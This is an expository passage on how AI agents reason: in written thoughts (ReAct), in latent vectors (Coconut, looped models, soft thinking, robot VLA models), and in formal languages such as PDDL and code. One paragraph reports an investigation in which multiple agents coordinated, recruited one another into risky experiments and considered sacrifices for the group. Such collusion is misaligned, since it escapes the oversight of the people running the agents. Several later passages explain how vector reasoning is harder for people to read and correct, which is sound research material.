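An agent that acts in the world can also use text to record what it learns beyond what was in the question. ReAct, a design from 2022, has a language model alternate between short written thoughts and actions, and adds the result of each action to the same text. If asked whether the river through Vienna is longer than the one through Paris, the model might write that it needs the first river's length, search for it, and receive a page about the Danube. It would then write that the Seine is next, search again, and compare the two lengths. The household robots in *Inner Monologue* worked in much the same way.

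The text is the agent's only memory of the task, unless its designers add another. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a process whose next token depends only on the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The model keeps internal vectors from earlier tokens, but it can recompute them from the text. Someone could therefore stop a ReAct agent after its first search, move the text to another computer and continue the task there, even with a different model.

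If this record lacked the page about the Danube, the agent would have to search again. It could probably do without the note that the Seine comes next, because it could work that out from the question and the first result. A thought matters more when it records something that the actions don't show, such as why the agent rejected an option twenty steps earlier. Cercola and colleagues' redundancy principle for robots would predict the same.

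An agent that keeps everything in one text needs more computation as the text grows. After 200 actions that each add 500 tokens, it has 100,000 tokens to read before its next action. Once the text outgrows the context window, the agent has to shorten it or move parts of it to a separate store, and it may drop a detail that matters later. An error in the text can also persist, since the model has no other memory to check it against.

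People have started to use these records as evidence. Puduppully and colleagues describe an August 2026 investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which read the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents after a hacking incident. The investigators reported that agents coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments, and that one considered sacrificing its own success for the group. Investigators can compare such passages with the log of an agent's actions to confirm that one agent recruited another, but not to confirm the reason it wrote down.

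## Continuous vectors in place of words

Writing a token lets a language model carry a result back to its first layer, but the model must first reduce the vector in its last layer to one entry from a fixed list. If that list has 131,072 entries, a token can carry at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that the real amount is much lower, because grammar and meaning make most tokens partly predictable. Latent reasoning avoids this limit by keeping the intermediate computation in vectors instead of words. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes this as removing the decoding step, so that each vector leads directly to the next.

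*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) compares the two capacities:

n tokens: n · log₂ |V| bits

m vectors: m · d · log₂ B bits

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary, d is the number of usable numbers in each vector, and B is how many values of each number the network can distinguish. A vector with 2,048 usable numbers and 16 distinguishable values for each can carry 8,192 bits, as much as 482 tokens. For some tasks this makes no difference. The order of three cups, for example, takes less than three bits and fits in one token. But a search that has to keep track of which of 50 places it has reached needs 50 bits, which takes at least three tokens but only a small part of one vector.

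Capacity is only an upper limit, however, and Chen and colleagues warn that the additional room may hold noise or accidental correlations instead of reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) reports that too much room can lower accuracy. Its system, FLaRe, learns to compress written solutions to school mathematics problems into a few vectors, and then to generate such vectors from the question alone. When the code grew from 8 vectors to 32, the share of solutions that a decoder could reconstruct exactly rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. A code that preserves more detail gives the model more to generate correctly. Across 66 versions of the compressor, reconstruction quality was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the resulting solutions (−0.12).

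### Small errors and discrete symbols

Choosing a token also discards small errors. If noise lowers the probability of the right token from 90% to 85%, the model will usually still write that token, and the next step starts from a clean copy. A vector passes the noise on. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses how it builds up. Suppose each step adds independent noise with variance σ² and multiplies any existing error by L. After M steps, the expected squared error is

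σ² · (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2M−2)) = σ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

With L = 1.1, this is 27σ² after ten steps and about 66,000σ² after fifty. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3σ², so a network that damps its own errors can reason in vectors for many steps. If the model reasons in tokens instead, noise large enough to change the choice of token makes it write down the wrong value, which all later steps then use.

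Experiments on small models fit this account. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that when researchers added noise to the hidden vectors during school mathematics problems, a model that reasoned partly in vectors and partly in tokens kept more of its accuracy than one that reasoned only in vectors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports that a network with continuous intermediate states did better than one that used written steps, but gradually lost accuracy on problems larger than those in its training. Networks whose states were rounded to discrete symbols stayed more accurate on these larger problems, especially if they had been trained to repair randomly corrupted states.

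Neither result requires English, and the shared codebook of Liu and colleagues gave a similar benefit with symbols that had no ordinary meaning. Some designs therefore use discrete tokens from their own vocabulary. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) clusters a model's hidden states and makes each cluster a new token. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) argues that discrete tokens can save as much computation as vectors.

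### How Coconut replaces written steps

The best-known latent method is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A language model normally turns its last hidden vector into a probability for each token, picks a token, and looks up that token's input vector for the next pass. Coconut skips these steps and uses the last hidden vector as the next input. One special marker switches this mode on after the question, and another switches it off before the answer. Between the markers, the model makes a fixed number of passes, each producing one continuous thought.

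An ordinary language model has never received such inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Training goes through several stages:

1. The model learns from complete written solutions.
2. One or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer.
3. The replacement extends to the second step, then the third, until only thoughts and the answer remain.

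The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaces, as long as it helps to predict what follows.

Hao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. ProsQA, which they created, gives the model a tangle of statements about made-up categories, for instance that every grimpus is a rorpus, and asks it to find the chain that links a named individual to the right category. The table includes versions of Coconut that lack one of its parts:

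| Method | GSM8K, % | ProsQA, % |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut, all steps replaced from the start | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged removal of steps, nothing in their place | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Staged removal of steps, identical pause tokens in their place | 24.1 | 96.6 |

Coconut does worse than written steps on mathematics but better on graph search. Counting each continuous thought as one token, it generates 8 tokens instead of 25 on GSM8K, and 14 instead of 49 on ProsQA.

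Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the ability of one vector to hold several possible next steps. In one problem, Alex belonged directly to four categories. When they interrupted the model after one thought and made it continue in words, its most probable category, "lempus", had a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through another of the four. The model had apparently kept several routes open and then dropped the bad ones, much like a breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time. A model that writes its steps has to name one category immediately, and when that choice led to a dead end, it sometimes produced a made-up statement to continue.

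Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer can determine whether a route connects two points in a graph of n points using a number of continuous thoughts proportional to n, compared with about n² written tokens.

But the table casts doubt on this explanation of the score. A model that went through the same staged training but used no thoughts reached 95.5%, and one with identical pause tokens reached 96.6%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the training schedule, which seems to have taught GPT-2 to find these short routes within its ordinary layers. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not limit performance on this task. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) argues that Coconut's benefits appear confined to a benchmark designed for it, and that its computing demands have limited it to six thoughts.

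The mathematics result is better evidence that the vectors help the model reason, even though Coconut scored lower there than written steps. It scored 12.5 points higher than the same training without continuous thoughts and 10 points higher than the version with pause tokens. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first continuous thought into tokens, it often matched an intermediate value in the calculation.

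### Vectors that learn from written steps

Coconut did no better than answering directly when it had to learn its thoughts from answers alone. Chen, Leong and colleagues investigated why, again with GPT-2 on school mathematics. They found that corrections, which start from the answer and have to pass back through every thought, changed the first thought but had little effect on the later ones. During training, the vectors also drifted away from the region occupied by the vectors of written steps. This resembles semantic drift between an instructor and an executor, because only the final result constrained the code in both cases.

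Training with written steps solved both problems, but the training method mattered. One method pulls each thought towards a fixed vector that represents the corresponding written step. Another trains a second network to reconstruct the written step from the thought, which can take any form that makes the reconstruction possible. The reconstruction method preserved more information, while forcing the vectors to match often removed useful variation. Models whose thoughts allowed a better reconstruction of the steps also tended to answer more accurately.

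So language is still the training signal for these vectors, even when no words remain in the finished system. Captions played the same role for the image classifiers of Mu and colleagues. This dependence on language also makes latent reasoning harder to extend to problems for which nobody has written out good steps.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

Coconut still produces its thoughts one after another. A looped model instead passes all its positions through the same block of layers again and again. If x is the input and TF is the block, the two kinds of computation are

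written steps: next text = text so far + one new token

looping: f₀ = vectors of x, fₖ₊₁ = TF(fₖ)

Ten loops through a six-layer block give 60 layers of computation in sequence, with the weights of only six.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the methods by drawing a problem as a graph in which each node is an intermediate result. A model that writes out its reasoning needs about one step per node. A looped model can compute all nodes on the same level together, so it needs about one loop per level. Adding 64 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 63 additions but only six levels. The shuffled cups work the same way. But if every result depends on the one before and nothing can be regrouped, there are as many levels as nodes, and looping saves no steps.

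They prove that (log n)^k loops can solve every problem in TCᵏ, which allows circuits of about that depth, while the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally assume, looped models can solve some problems in fewer steps than models that write out their reasoning. Coconut has the same advantage in theory. However, the proof allows the vectors to grow with the problem, so taking fewer steps may require larger vectors.

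Small trained models showed the expected pattern. The table gives the accuracy of each method and the number of loops or written steps it used:

| Task | Looped model | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a list of 64 reorderings | 100.0% with 6 loops | 100.0% with 32 steps |
| Finding whether a route exists | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100.0% with 64 steps |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
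| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

A loop does more arithmetic than a written step because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time, since writing one token leaves much of the hardware idle.

Written steps have the advantage in approximate counting, such as estimating how many combinations of true and false satisfy a long logical formula. Listing every combination would take too long, but a model can write down random ones, check each and keep a tally. The randomness comes from the ordinary sampling of tokens. A looped model that does the same computation every time has no such source. Xu and Sato prove that written steps can solve some of these problems that looping and Coconut cannot, provided that an efficient solution requires randomness, which nobody has proved. In a related experiment,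 models had to produce valid colourings of a graph at random, each with equal probability. Written steps came closer to this, while the looped model kept returning to a small subset of the colourings.

This advantage comes from randomness rather than from words. The theorem covers latent models that are deterministic until they write the answer, but a designer could add random noise to the vectors, as Bengio did in his equations for the conscious state.

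### Mixing several words into one vector

Soft thinking is a compromise between tokens and free vectors, and it works with existing models without further training. The model computes its usual probabilities for the next token, but instead of picking one, it averages the tokens' input vectors:

input = Σᵢ pᵢ · eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its vector. If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is a mixture of both vectors. This was meant to let the model follow both lines of reasoning at once.

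Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that it mostly follows one. They tested three models with 32 billion parameters on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The table shows average scores:

| Model | Most likely token | Token sampled at random | Soft thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
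| Skywork-OR1 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 |

To find out why soft thinking did worse than ordinary sampling, Wu and colleagues ran nearly a million steps of QwQ's reasoning three times: with the full mixture as input, with only its most likely token, and with only the second most likely. The predictions from the mixture were almost the same as those from the most likely token and usually very different from those from the second. In another test, they mixed two tokens in the proportions 60 to 40 and looked at the vectors inside the network. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but the less likely one then faded. The mixture therefore has much the same effect as its most likely token alone, and the model gets stuck on its most confident path.

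Adding random variation to the proportions helped, and with the best method, soft thinking scored higher than both its original version and ordinary written reasoning. But the randomness makes the model explore different paths on different attempts, so the higher scores aren't evidence that one attempt follows several paths.

These models had learned only from single tokens. A model trained on mixtures or hidden vectors could learn to keep several options open, so the finding doesn't rule out the search that Hao and colleagues describe. It does show that being able to hold two ideas in one vector is different from being able to reason about both.

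### The gap between latent and written reasoning in 2026

Coconut's successors matched written steps on GPT-2 but fell behind them on larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) nearly closed this gap with a looped model called LOTUS. It places 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and passes them through the whole language model repeatedly. During training, each block predicts all the tokens of one written step at once. In use, the model writes only the answer, without decoding these tokens. The table also gives results for CODI + SIM-CoT, an earlier latent method that takes the same number of steps in sequence.

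| Model (GSM8K accuracy, %) | Written steps | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.12 billion parameters | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

With the three-billion-parameter model, LOTUS spent 133 milliseconds thinking about each problem, compared with 339 for steps written as compact equations. When the steps were full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written steps took 964, with about equal accuracy (68.1% for LOTUS and 68.4% for written steps). On three other sets of problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9% accuracy, slightly above the 62.1% for written steps.

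The loops and the written steps in training both contributed. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3% without the written steps in training, and to 14.6% with two loops instead of six. With one position per step instead of 25, it was 49.7%, so one position evidently couldn't replace a whole equation, despite a vector's large theoretical capacity.

The methods in this comparison differ in both running time and amount of computation. LOTUS finishes sooner because it updates 150 positions at once, but it does this six times, for a total of 900 updates. In the GPT-2 experiments, a solution written in compact equations was only about 25 tokens long. The speed advantage of LOTUS might shrink or disappear on a busy server, where other users' requests would use the otherwise idle hardware. In Wang's tests with equal amounts of computation, neither latent nor written reasoning did better on every task.

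FLaRe gets similar results by a different method, starting with random noise and refining all its vectors together in 20 steps. After further training on its own successful solutions, it reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning on arithmetic problems, in a quarter of the time. Much of the wording in the written solutions apparently made them harder to encode. When the compressor took in full sentences, 40.9% of answers were correct. This rose to 46.3% when it took in only the equations but still had to reconstruct the sentences, and to 50.7% when it had to reconstruct both forms.

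These experiments used small models and short problems. LOTUS has six blocks because 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, and it has to write out anything longer. Its success is therefore weak evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning on competition problems is far longer.

### Robots that reason in vectors

Robots have more to gain from faster reasoning because their surroundings change while they generate text. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought works because it provides structured intermediate reasoning, not because it is in natural language. Their robot model, LaRA-VLA, first learns to describe the subtask, target object and movement in text, and to predict the visual vector of the next camera image. Training then replaces the text with vectors in stages, as in Coconut. Finally, a separate action module learns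 to produce smooth movements from these vectors.

They compared different forms of reasoning on four simulated tasks, with 24 attempts at each:

| Reasoning | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Written text | 58.3 |
| Vectors in place of text | 64.6 |
| Vectors that predict the next image | 63.5 |
| Both kinds of vector | 68.8 |

In 96 attempts per row, the robot succeeded six more times with vectors in place of text than with written text, a difference that could easily be chance. It succeeded 13 more times with both kinds of vector than with no reasoning. The comparison also lacks a control that was revealing for Coconut, which here would be a robot that goes through the same staged training and then runs without the vectors. Lu and colleagues' TacitVLA gained from reasoning text that it saw only in training, so LaRA-VLA's vectors may contribute less while the robot is acting than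 the table suggests.

LaRA-VLA took 135 milliseconds to respond, compared with 4,434 for a robot with embodied chain of thought. That robot's model was almost twice as large and produced its movements token by token, so writing out its reasoning accounts for only part of the difference. Bai and colleagues limit each reasoning step to a single vector, because using more can make the vectors all alike.

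Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, ask what should play the role of language in a robot. They object to the timescale of text. A sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf" stays the same through dozens of small movements and gives little guidance about the next one. But language is useful because another person or model can take over a line of reasoning and continue it, and they want to keep that property. They therefore look for vectors that another copy of the robot's model can use.

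The model produces up to two thought vectors before each series of 16 movements. An encoder compresses each vector into a code of 128 numbers, and training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution so that they share a common layout. A second model, the teacher, decodes the same codes and tries to predict the correct movements from them, and training changes the codes if it predicts badly.

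On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 58.0% for π0.5 to 64.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from tests with objects in new positions, where success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, and tests with a different task, where it rose from 24.8% to 37.1%. Removing the teacher's test, the common layout or the thoughts lowered both results. On two real robots, success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5. In one trial, somebody threw a pair of green socks from the left of the workspace to the right while the robot was reaching for them, and the thought vectors moved from the pattern for "socks on the left" to the one for "socks on the right".

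The teacher is a weak test of whether another model can understand the code. Its weights are a running average of the first model's weights, so the two are nearly identical and change together. A separately trained robot would have its own encoder and decoder, and nothing would make it arrange its 128 numbers in the same way. Giving both codes the same bell-shaped distribution wouldn't align them, because swapping two of the numbers throughout one code would change its messages without changing the distribution.

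### Agents that exchange hidden vectors

Language-model agents usually send one another text. The sender turns its vectors into tokens one at a time, and the receiver turns the tokens back into vectors. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes systems that skip both conversions and pass hidden vectors directly to the receiver. In an early example from 2023, language models debated through embeddings, the vectors that normally stand for tokens. Yu and colleagues expect such messages to be faster, because the receiver doesn't have to wait for the sender to finish writing, and to preserve more of the meaning. The gain in speed follows fairly directly from the design, but a gain in accuracy is less certain because it depends on the receiver making good use of the extra detail. In soft thinking, for example, the model makes little use of it.

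*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* applies the idea to messages from an agent's tools, such as a long web page that a search returns. A compressor turns the page into a few vectors, taking into account the agent's instructions and its reasoning so far. Researchers train the compressor, without changing the agent's own weights, so that the agent takes the same next action after receiving only the vectors as it does after reading the full page. This should shorten the agent's input considerably. But because the compressor learns to keep what matters for the next action, it may drop a detail that becomes important twenty actions later, and the agent may then have to fetch the page again.

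The compressor is also trained to produce vectors for one particular agent. Vectors can differ in length between language models, and even when the lengths match, the same position can mean different things. Developers could train an adapter to translate between two models, but, as with the modules of a global workspace, a group of models that each had their own code would need many adapters. A common vector code would reduce that number, but every new model would have to learn it first. Models from different companies can already read English. The prompts that Agrawal and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B worked in GPT-4.1 mini without an adapter.

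### Reading, storing and correcting a vector

Some vectors can be turned back into words. When Fan and colleagues applied the model's ordinary output step to LOTUS's 150 positions, the most likely token matched the written solution 70.9% of the time, and the correct token was among the top five 85.8% of the time. The positions also gave some probability to intermediate numbers from other valid solutions that the model had never been shown. FLaRe has a decoder for the same purpose. In one version, solutions decoded from its vectors led to the right answer 53.2% of the time, while the model answered correctly from the same vectors only 47.1% of the time. So a person who reads the decoded solution may see correct reasoning next to a wrong answer. Written reasoning can also be misleading, but a person reading it sees the same tokens that the model takes as input.

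Storing vectors is also a problem. A vector is useful only to a model that interprets it in the same way, so retraining the model could make stored vectors unreadable, and anyone who keeps them also has to keep the old model or its decoder. A note such as "treasure two left of the heart" remains usable after any number of updates.

In practice, the difference between words and vectors matters most when a person wants to correct an agent's reasoning. A person could correct Zawalski and colleagues' robot with a single remark, because ChatGPT could rewrite the robot's reasoning text to fit. A person cannot edit LaRA-VLA's vectors by hand in a comparable way. FLaRe might allow indirect correction, because its encoder could turn a corrected solution back into vectors, but only for the model that learned to use that encoder.

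A system can reason partly in vectors and partly in words. The model in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* writes text with a larger share of numbers than ordinary written reasoning, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. If it writes "47" where the total should be 74, someone can see the mistake and correct it before the next step, even if the model computed the total entirely in vectors.

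## Planning languages and programs in place of sentences

If an agent's intermediate code is in a formal language, a program can check it for mistakes, so a person doesn't have to. A formal language has exact rules of syntax and meaning, like the regular expressions in the string-editing experiment. The usual formal language for plans is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

### A block problem in English and in PDDL

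Here is a small problem in English. A blue block is on an orange block, and a red block is beside them on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one, moving one block at a time.

In PDDL, a problem file lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal:

```
(:objects red blue orange)
(:init (ontable red) (ontable orange) (on blue orange)
       (clear red) (clear blue) (handempty))
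(:goal (on orange blue))
```

Terms such as "on" and "clear" are predicates. Each expresses a property of an object or a relation between objects. A separate domain file defines the actions for all problems of this kind. Here there are four: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, unstacking it from another block, and stacking it on one. The definition of stacking is

```
(:action stack
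  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (clear ?y)) (not (holding ?x))))
```

Because ?x and ?y can stand for any blocks, one definition covers every pair, much as Goyal and Bengio's rule about hungry people covers every person. The preconditions must be true before the action, and the effects update the facts for the next one:

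| Step | Must be true before | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange and clear, hand is empty | Holding blue, orange is clear |
| Put down blue | Holding blue | Blue is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Holding orange |
| Stack orange on blue | Holding orange, blue is clear | Orange is on blue |

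A program called a validator can check any plan in this way. If a plan started by picking up the orange block, the validator would reject it, because the orange block isn't clear.

A planner finds plans by searching through the possible states. With three blocks and a hand there are only 22 states, so the planner can check them all. If the goal were to have orange on blue and blue on orange at the same time, it would find that none of the 22 states fits, which proves that no plan exists. Ten blocks have about 105 million states, so practical planners use the action definitions to estimate which states are closest to the goal, and try those first.

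Language models have been much worse at recognising impossible goals. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave 100 impossible block problems to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It called 27 impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. In one answer, it treated block a as being on block c because a was on b and b was on c, which is a fair reading of "on top of" in English. To rule out such readings, the researchers wrote these problems in PDDL, where "on" refers only to the block directly underneath.

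PDDL's disadvantage is that someone or something has to supply the predicates. The domain above has none for weight, so a planner would keep proposing to lift a block that is too heavy. An engineer could add one, but only after thinking of the problem. The robot in *Inner Monologue* could respond to a remark about a heavy block because its plan and feedback were both ordinary text.

### The case for explicit target languages

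In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (2022), Geffner argues that a machine can learn the predicates. He starts from a 1960 claim by John McCarthy, a founder of AI, that a machine can probably discover an abstraction only if it has a fairly simple way to represent it. McCarthy later concluded that this requires a logical language.

Geffner agrees with Goyal and Bengio that generalisation comes from reusable pieces of knowledge, but finds their discussion of inductive biases too vague for researchers to work out what a network should learn. Goyal and Bengio also see language as relevant, but they mean natural language, whereas Geffner wants the learner to express what it learns in a formal language whose meaning is fixed beforehand. If the learner finds a short PDDL domain that fits three blocks, researchers can see from the definitions why it also works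 for thirty. A trained network may generalise equally well, but it is harder to say why.

Programs can also write in these languages, which were designed for human authors. In one version of the learning problem, the program receives a graph with a dot for each state and an arrow for each possible move, but no information about what the states contain. It must find the simplest PDDL domain that would produce the same graph. From a single graph of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, such a program learned a domain that is correct for any number of disks and pegs.

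The program used one predicate, p(x, y), to mean "y is on x" when x and y are different and "x is clear" when they are the same. English has no word for this combination. This is a small counterexample to treating names as a guide to good variables, since the most compact set of variables isn't always one that people have named.

A policy can be just as compact. Let H mean that the hand is holding a block, and n be the number of blocks above block x. Two rules are enough to clear x in any arrangement:

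{not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases}

{H, n > 0} → {not H, n unchanged}

The first rule picks up a block from above x, and the second puts it somewhere else.

Geffner's examples are deliberately small, and the Hanoi program needed a graph whose states were already separate, which a robot with a camera doesn't get. Geffner accepts that finding the variables in raw data is a key obstacle, but considers it a technical problem that researchers can solve.

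### Replacing the familiar words

Block problems can also show how much a model's plans depend on the ordinary associations of words. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) objected that most claims about planning by language models came from everyday tasks, where a model might recall a plan instead of making one. Their benchmark generates problems in PDDL, turns them into English with templates, and translates the model's plan back so that a validator can check it. The main test has 600 problems with three to five blocks. In other tests, the model must, for example, check a plan or make a new one after an unexpected change.

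The prompt always states the rules, so a model needs no prior knowledge of blocks. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but changes the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", and "on" becomes "craves". The plan in the table above would start with "feast blue from orange". A third version uses random strings, but all three versions are the same problem for a planner.

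| Problems solved, % | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| Fast Downward (a planner) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Valmeekam and colleagues took GPT-4's drop in performance as a sign that it was matching patterns rather than reasoning. When they later gave it a key for translating the strange words back into ordinary ones, it still solved only 10% of the problems, so it couldn't use the key reliably.

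These scores are out of date, and results for newer models vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose tests include models from 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery problems without help and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. The tests used 50 problems, and a language model judged each plan against a reference plan, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives.

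Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the problems in PDDL and had no tools, and a validator checked every plan.

| Problems solved, out of 360 | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
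| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planner) | 234 | 234 |

Language models once depended entirely on familiar words to plan, but now depend on them only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and it often recognised four of the domains from the structure of their rules. But in the four domains it never recognised, random names lowered its total only from 141 to 134, so remembering similar puzzles can't be the main explanation for its performance.

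How a model processes words internally may explain part of this improvement. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, which solved 96% of ordinary four-block problems. With 15 replacement vocabularies, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were unrelated, evidently because the words' old associations interfered.

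As QwQ reasoned, its internal vectors for "attack" became more like its vectors for other replacements of "pick up", until the change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted vectors from later in the reasoning near the start of the reasoning on new problems, and accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The base model, which lacks QwQ's reasoning training, adapted in much the same way when it read QwQ's text. A long chain of thought can therefore gradually give a word the meaning the rules assign to it, whereas PDDL fixes that meaning from the start.

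### Translating sentences for a planner

A hybrid system can use English for the request and PDDL for the search. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an expert writes the domain file once. GPT-4 translates each new problem into a problem file, a planner solves it, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. The system solved 90% of 20 block problems, while GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan for 30%.

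The system solved no problems unless GPT-4 was shown one example problem with its PDDL version. In one such failure, GPT-4 invented a predicate called "empty" and left out the fact that a block was on the table. A planner will stop at an unknown predicate, but it can't detect a wrong goal. If the translation swapped the two blocks in "orange on blue", the planner would return a valid plan for putting blue on orange.

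In the newer system of La Malfa and colleagues, language models write the domain file as well and revise both files in response to error messages. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.3% to 100% on Mystery problems, and from 49.3% to 100% on delivering packages by truck and plane. It made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. It also made little difference for either model on scheduling meetings, which mostly requires satisfying constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions.

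### Programs as policies and as thoughts

PDDL describes actions but not how to move a gripper. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write Python programs that control a robot directly. If the request is to move a Coke can a bit to the right, a plan in sentences would be to pick it up, move a bit right and put it down, but the robot would need an existing skill for "move a bit right". The program instead keeps moving the gripper until it has the can, reads the gripper's position, moves it ten centimetres to the right, and lets go. It replaces the vague phrase with a number and includes a loop that responds to what the robot sees.

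The program still depends on ordinary language in two ways. It can call the language model to find out which object "the sea-colored block" refers to. Function names also matter to the model that writes the program, although Python would run the same program if the names were random. In one example, the name get_obj_bbox_xyxy was the only clue to what a function returned, and the model correctly inferred that the function returned the corners of a box around an object.

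Someone also has to supply the functions that the programs call. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that coding agents' success depends on how abstract these functions are. A function that picks up a named object handles most of the difficulty, while one that sets a motor's speed leaves it all to the program. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies the gap between discrete code and continuous, uncertain movement as the main bottleneck. Feedback narrows this gap. According to *CaP-X* (2026), agents approach human reliability on several manipulation tasks without further training when they can run a program, see what changed and revise the code.

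Programs can also represent beliefs. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, propose a modern version of Fodor's language of thought in which the sentences of thought are probabilistic programs. A language model translates each English sentence into code, and a separate inference program calculates what follows. One of their domains is tug-of-war. In a simplified version, each player is strong or weak with equal probability, a strong player always beats a weak one, and equal players each win half the time. The sentence "Alice beat Bob" becomes a condition on the possible worlds, and

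P(Alice is strong | Alice beat Bob) = (¼ · 1 + ¼ · ½) / ½ = ¾

The two terms in the numerator correspond to the worlds where only Alice is strong and where both are. English carries the information into the system, but the inference doesn't use English. This fits the claim that language serves for storage and messages, and contradicts the claim that words are the medium of reasoning. Wong and colleagues present a framework with small illustrative examples, which show that such a system can be built at a small scale but not that it would work better than a language model at full scale.

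### Sentences that have to obey rules

A planner that needs a complete formal problem is of little use when a robot doesn't yet know what is in the room. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera et al., 2025) therefore lets a language model choose the actions and uses PDDL to constrain it. The system, SCLPlan, adds two components to a ReAct agent. One checks the preconditions of each proposed action and tries to supply any missing steps, such as opening a microwave before putting a bowl in it. The other is a planner that looks for a complete solution at every step and takes over if it finds one.

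| Tasks completed, % | Language model only | With precondition checks | With checks and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 household tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 35.1 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| Same tasks, GPT-4o | 61.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| 16 harder tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 6.2 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| Same harder tasks, GPT-4o | 31.2 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
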